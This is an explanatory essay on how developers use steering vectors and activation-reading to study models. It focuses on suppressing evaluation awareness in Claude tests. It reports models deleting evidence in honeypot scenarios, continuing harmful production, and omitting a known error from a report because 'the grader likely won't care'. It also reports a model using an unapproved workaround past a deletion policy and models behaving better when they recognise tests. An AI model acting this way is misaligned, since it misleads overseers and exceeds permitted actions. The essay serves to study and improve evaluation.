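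*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which lists the methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a family of lightweight training methods that includes LoRA. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers were furious, and one quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* called the plan "appalling". Anthropic apologised and, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reversed the plan within 48 hours. The company told Fortune (2026) that it would now visibly reroute flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos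 5, describes this visible rerouting as the current safeguard and notes that it replaced an earlier version, which the card still discusses in its section on the model's welfare.

In an explanation that frb1 reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said it had made the safeguards invisible mainly for speed. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The company thought it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false alarms.

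Benchmarks like AxBench don't measure either of these advantages. The job was also unusually well suited to steering, because the aim was to make answers worse. It would have done little harm if steering had made the model less competent, which is the side effect that limits its use nearly everywhere else.

The passage shows that a developer with every method available considered steering vectors suitable for a live product. It doesn't show that any vector was ever used, because the card listed three methods only as examples, after the words "methods such as". It also doesn't rank steering against a modified prompt or a small trained change. The withdrawal doesn't show how well steering worked either, because critics objected to the secrecy and to the restriction itself.

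### Suppressing a model's sense of being tested

Anthropic's most developed use of steering is in pre-release tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so a good score may be weak evidence of how it will behave after release. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* traces how quickly this evaluation awareness became a problem. In March 2024 Claude 3 Opus remarked that one test looked unrealistic. In September 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of the tests run by Apollo, an outside evaluator. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had shown little deception in Apollo's tests, but Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised it was being tested.

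For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers tried to weaken the model's internal representations of being tested and then repeated the tests. They chose 14 vectors that they suspected were involved. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four of these ten had become more active on such tests during training. The other four vectors came from pairs of prompts. One was the activation on "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation on "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered against each vector at every token.

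People made nearly all the choices. They picked the vectors and tuned the strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effect that left the text coherent. A classifier removed garbled transcripts from the results. Long conversations needed a lower strength than single tasks. Anthropic says more systematic ways of setting the strength would increase confidence in experiments like these.

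The main test had 100 invented situations, called honeypots, that give a model a chance to misbehave and apparently get away with it. In one, the model has been leaking its employer's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose the leaks, but the model can delete the evidence during a maintenance period without leaving a record. The table shows the results for this test and two others.

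| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention tests less often, but only some made it misbehave. As a control, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features of the same size. These random features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions, in 1,000 attempts if each feature ran on all 100 prompts. General damage to the model is therefore an unlikely explanation for the SAE results. The control is weaker for the vectors made from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not scale those to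 a standard size.

The most striking example came from one of those vectors, which steered the model away from "undergoing testing". The unsteered model refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test, but the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files. An unstated suspicion that the model was being tested may have caused the refusal. Anthropic also considers that the vector may instead have impaired the model's reasoning, and it could not fully rule out that some vectors mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour.

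The 9% figure may also be a poor estimate of the misconduct rate in real use, because steering can push activations outside their normal range. Suppose the component that represents being tested is 2 during a test and 0 in ordinary work. Subtracting 5 during a test leaves it at −3, which the model never reaches in either setting. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model scored zero partly because it recognised the tests, but much weaker evidence of what it would have scored if it hadn't.

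The researchers also steered the model in 50 longer audits, in which another model set up scenarios over many turns. Several vectors increased bad behaviour, and the strongest increased it clearly more than random features did. When the researchers suppressed the "Fake or suspicious content" feature, a model in charge of mining equipment kept production at its maximum after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own. It did not behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any setting.

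The vectors had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved during training, and some raised its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots above that of Sonnet 4. Because the finished model reacted less, Anthropic concluded that later training had improved its behaviour in ways that did not depend on spotting tests. It would have been hard to tell from ordinary test scores whether the model behaved better or was only better at spotting tests.

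The team then checked whether the features predicted the model's behavior when nobody was steering it. From 1,000 honeypot answers by the earlier version, they examined those that did not mention a test. The activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted which of these answers were misaligned only slightly better than chance. Evaluation awareness, as measured by these features, therefore explains only a small part of why the model behaved well in some answers and badly in others.

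### Why training is a poor substitute here

Panickssery asks why one would not just train for the behaviour one wants. In this case there is a good reason: training would change the model that will ship, and the developer wants to know how that model behaves when it does not think it is being tested.

A developer could train a copy and discard it afterwards, but any misconduct might then come from the new training. Choosing the training data is also hard. Rewarding a model for not mentioning tests could teach it to recognise them without saying so, which would make matters worse. A prompt saying that the situation is real is easy to try, but it is unlikely to work on a model that is good at spotting tests.

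Steering also alters the model under test, so the same objection applies, but less strongly, because steering leaves the weights unchanged, stops when the test ends, and can be compared directly with a random vector of the same size. Sutton's forecast has less force here, since the vector only has to reveal something about the model and doesn't have to produce good behaviour better than training does. People still have to choose and check the vectors, and may have to do so again for the next model.

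More realistic tests are the serious alternative to steering, and Anthropic says its results "point strongly" to the need for them. But such tests are getting harder to build. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes work by the UK AI Security Institute, which asked models to tell real deployment data from synthetic imitations. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 was right 95% of the time. The difficulty of building realistic tests makes steering more useful while it works, but it is still unsettled whether steering weakens in larger models.

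### The technique in 2026

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had little effect on other tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's two interpretations. The tests might understate the model's willingness to help with misuse in deployment, or the model might recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right. He also reports that steering made the model talk less about being tested but, under some conditions, had little effect on its unspoken awareness. A drop in such remarks therefore doesn't by itself show that the vector worked.

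For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used the same three contrasting vectors as in its previous test. Applying them increased deception and the omission of important information slightly more than in earlier models, though the company still called the effect modest. Repeating a method makes models easier to compare, but the same method can produce a vector that affects one model more strongly than another. The larger effect therefore doesn't prove that Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on noticing tests.

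Such checks are still needed. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Tests also seemed largely distinguishable from real use in the model's internal representations, although the company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### Reading activations without changing them

In July, the Opus 5 card's section on internals described a different approach, which reads activations without changing them. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a trained system that turns the activations at each token into a short text description. An investigator built on Claude then searched transcripts that other monitors had flagged, looking for places where the descriptions did not match what the model had written.

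In one task, the model noticed while auditing expenses that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without a note. In another task, a policy stopped the model from deleting database rows, and the model used a workaround without asking. The descriptions suggested that it assumed the user had approved the workaround, but the user had not.

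This is closer to what Steinhardt proposed, since a trained system does the interpreting and an AI agent does much of the searching. Nobody had to guess in advance that a feature for graders would matter. But reading the representation can't establish that the thought about a grader caused the missing note. To test that, someone would have to suppress the representation and see whether the note came back. Steering therefore has a new use as a follow-up experiment to what the learned reader finds.

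The descriptions could also be wrong. Claude models carried out the investigation and grouped the findings before people reviewed them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique of an earlier card, warns that evaluators from the same family as the model may agree with one another because they share assumptions. The activations also came from an earlier version of Opus 5 than the one Anthropic released.

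A company could also read activations in a product, using a probe to flag dangerous requests with little compute and without altering the answer. Fable 5 uses classifiers to detect requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, but where Anthropic introduces them in the card, it doesn't specify whether they read the text, the activations or both. They therefore can't be counted as a known use of probes. If they do include probes, they would be evidence for using internals in monitoring but little evidence about steering, because flagged requests are blocked or sent to another model.

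### The GPT-4o case

OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025 with a better system prompt and better training, without any known use of these methods. Potts adds that the company found the causes through "free-form analysis", meaning ordinary investigation without a formal study of the model's circuits.

Training was a good way to fix the flattery, for reasons that don't apply to evaluation awareness. Flattery is visible in a model's answers, so people could find it and check whether it was gone. OpenAI also wanted a lasting change for every user and had no reason to preserve the model as it was. Researchers have built steering vectors for this trait, so one might have reduced the flattery too. But nothing in this case suggests that one would have worked better, and OpenAI's existing methods were enough.

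In August 2025, Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a model, he would rely on a massive amount of hostile behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 card, published the following month, described tests that had already begun to fail in one respect, because the model recognised them as tests.

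That card also shows how a hand-made intervention can help to check a fix for flattery. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with its predecessor by exaggerating the difference between them. The method works on logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token:

amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

If a token scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, setting α to 1 gives 4. With this setting, the model sometimes answered a mistaken user with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic suspects that this bluntness came from its efforts to reduce sycophancy, and that taking them too far could make a model rude. Training changed the behaviour, and a simple handwritten formula showed where more of the same training might lead.

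### What developers choose to publish

All this evidence reached the public through the developers. OpenAI may have studied GPT-4o's internals without saying so. Nearly all the known cases of steering come from Anthropic, which invests heavily in interpretability and has an interest in showing that it is useful. A company that tried a steering vector and found that a prompt worked better would have little reason to report it.

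Developers deliberately leave things out of even detailed system cards. In a passage Willison quotes from the Claude Haiku 4.5 card, Anthropic says it chose not to report full results for one set of tests because the model had so often recognised them as tests, which is a sensible reason. Users of Fable 5 learned that steering vectors might be altering their answers only because Anthropic disclosed it in that model's card. A developer that used the same method without disclosing it would be very hard to catch, so the small number of known cases is a poor guide to how often companies steer their products.
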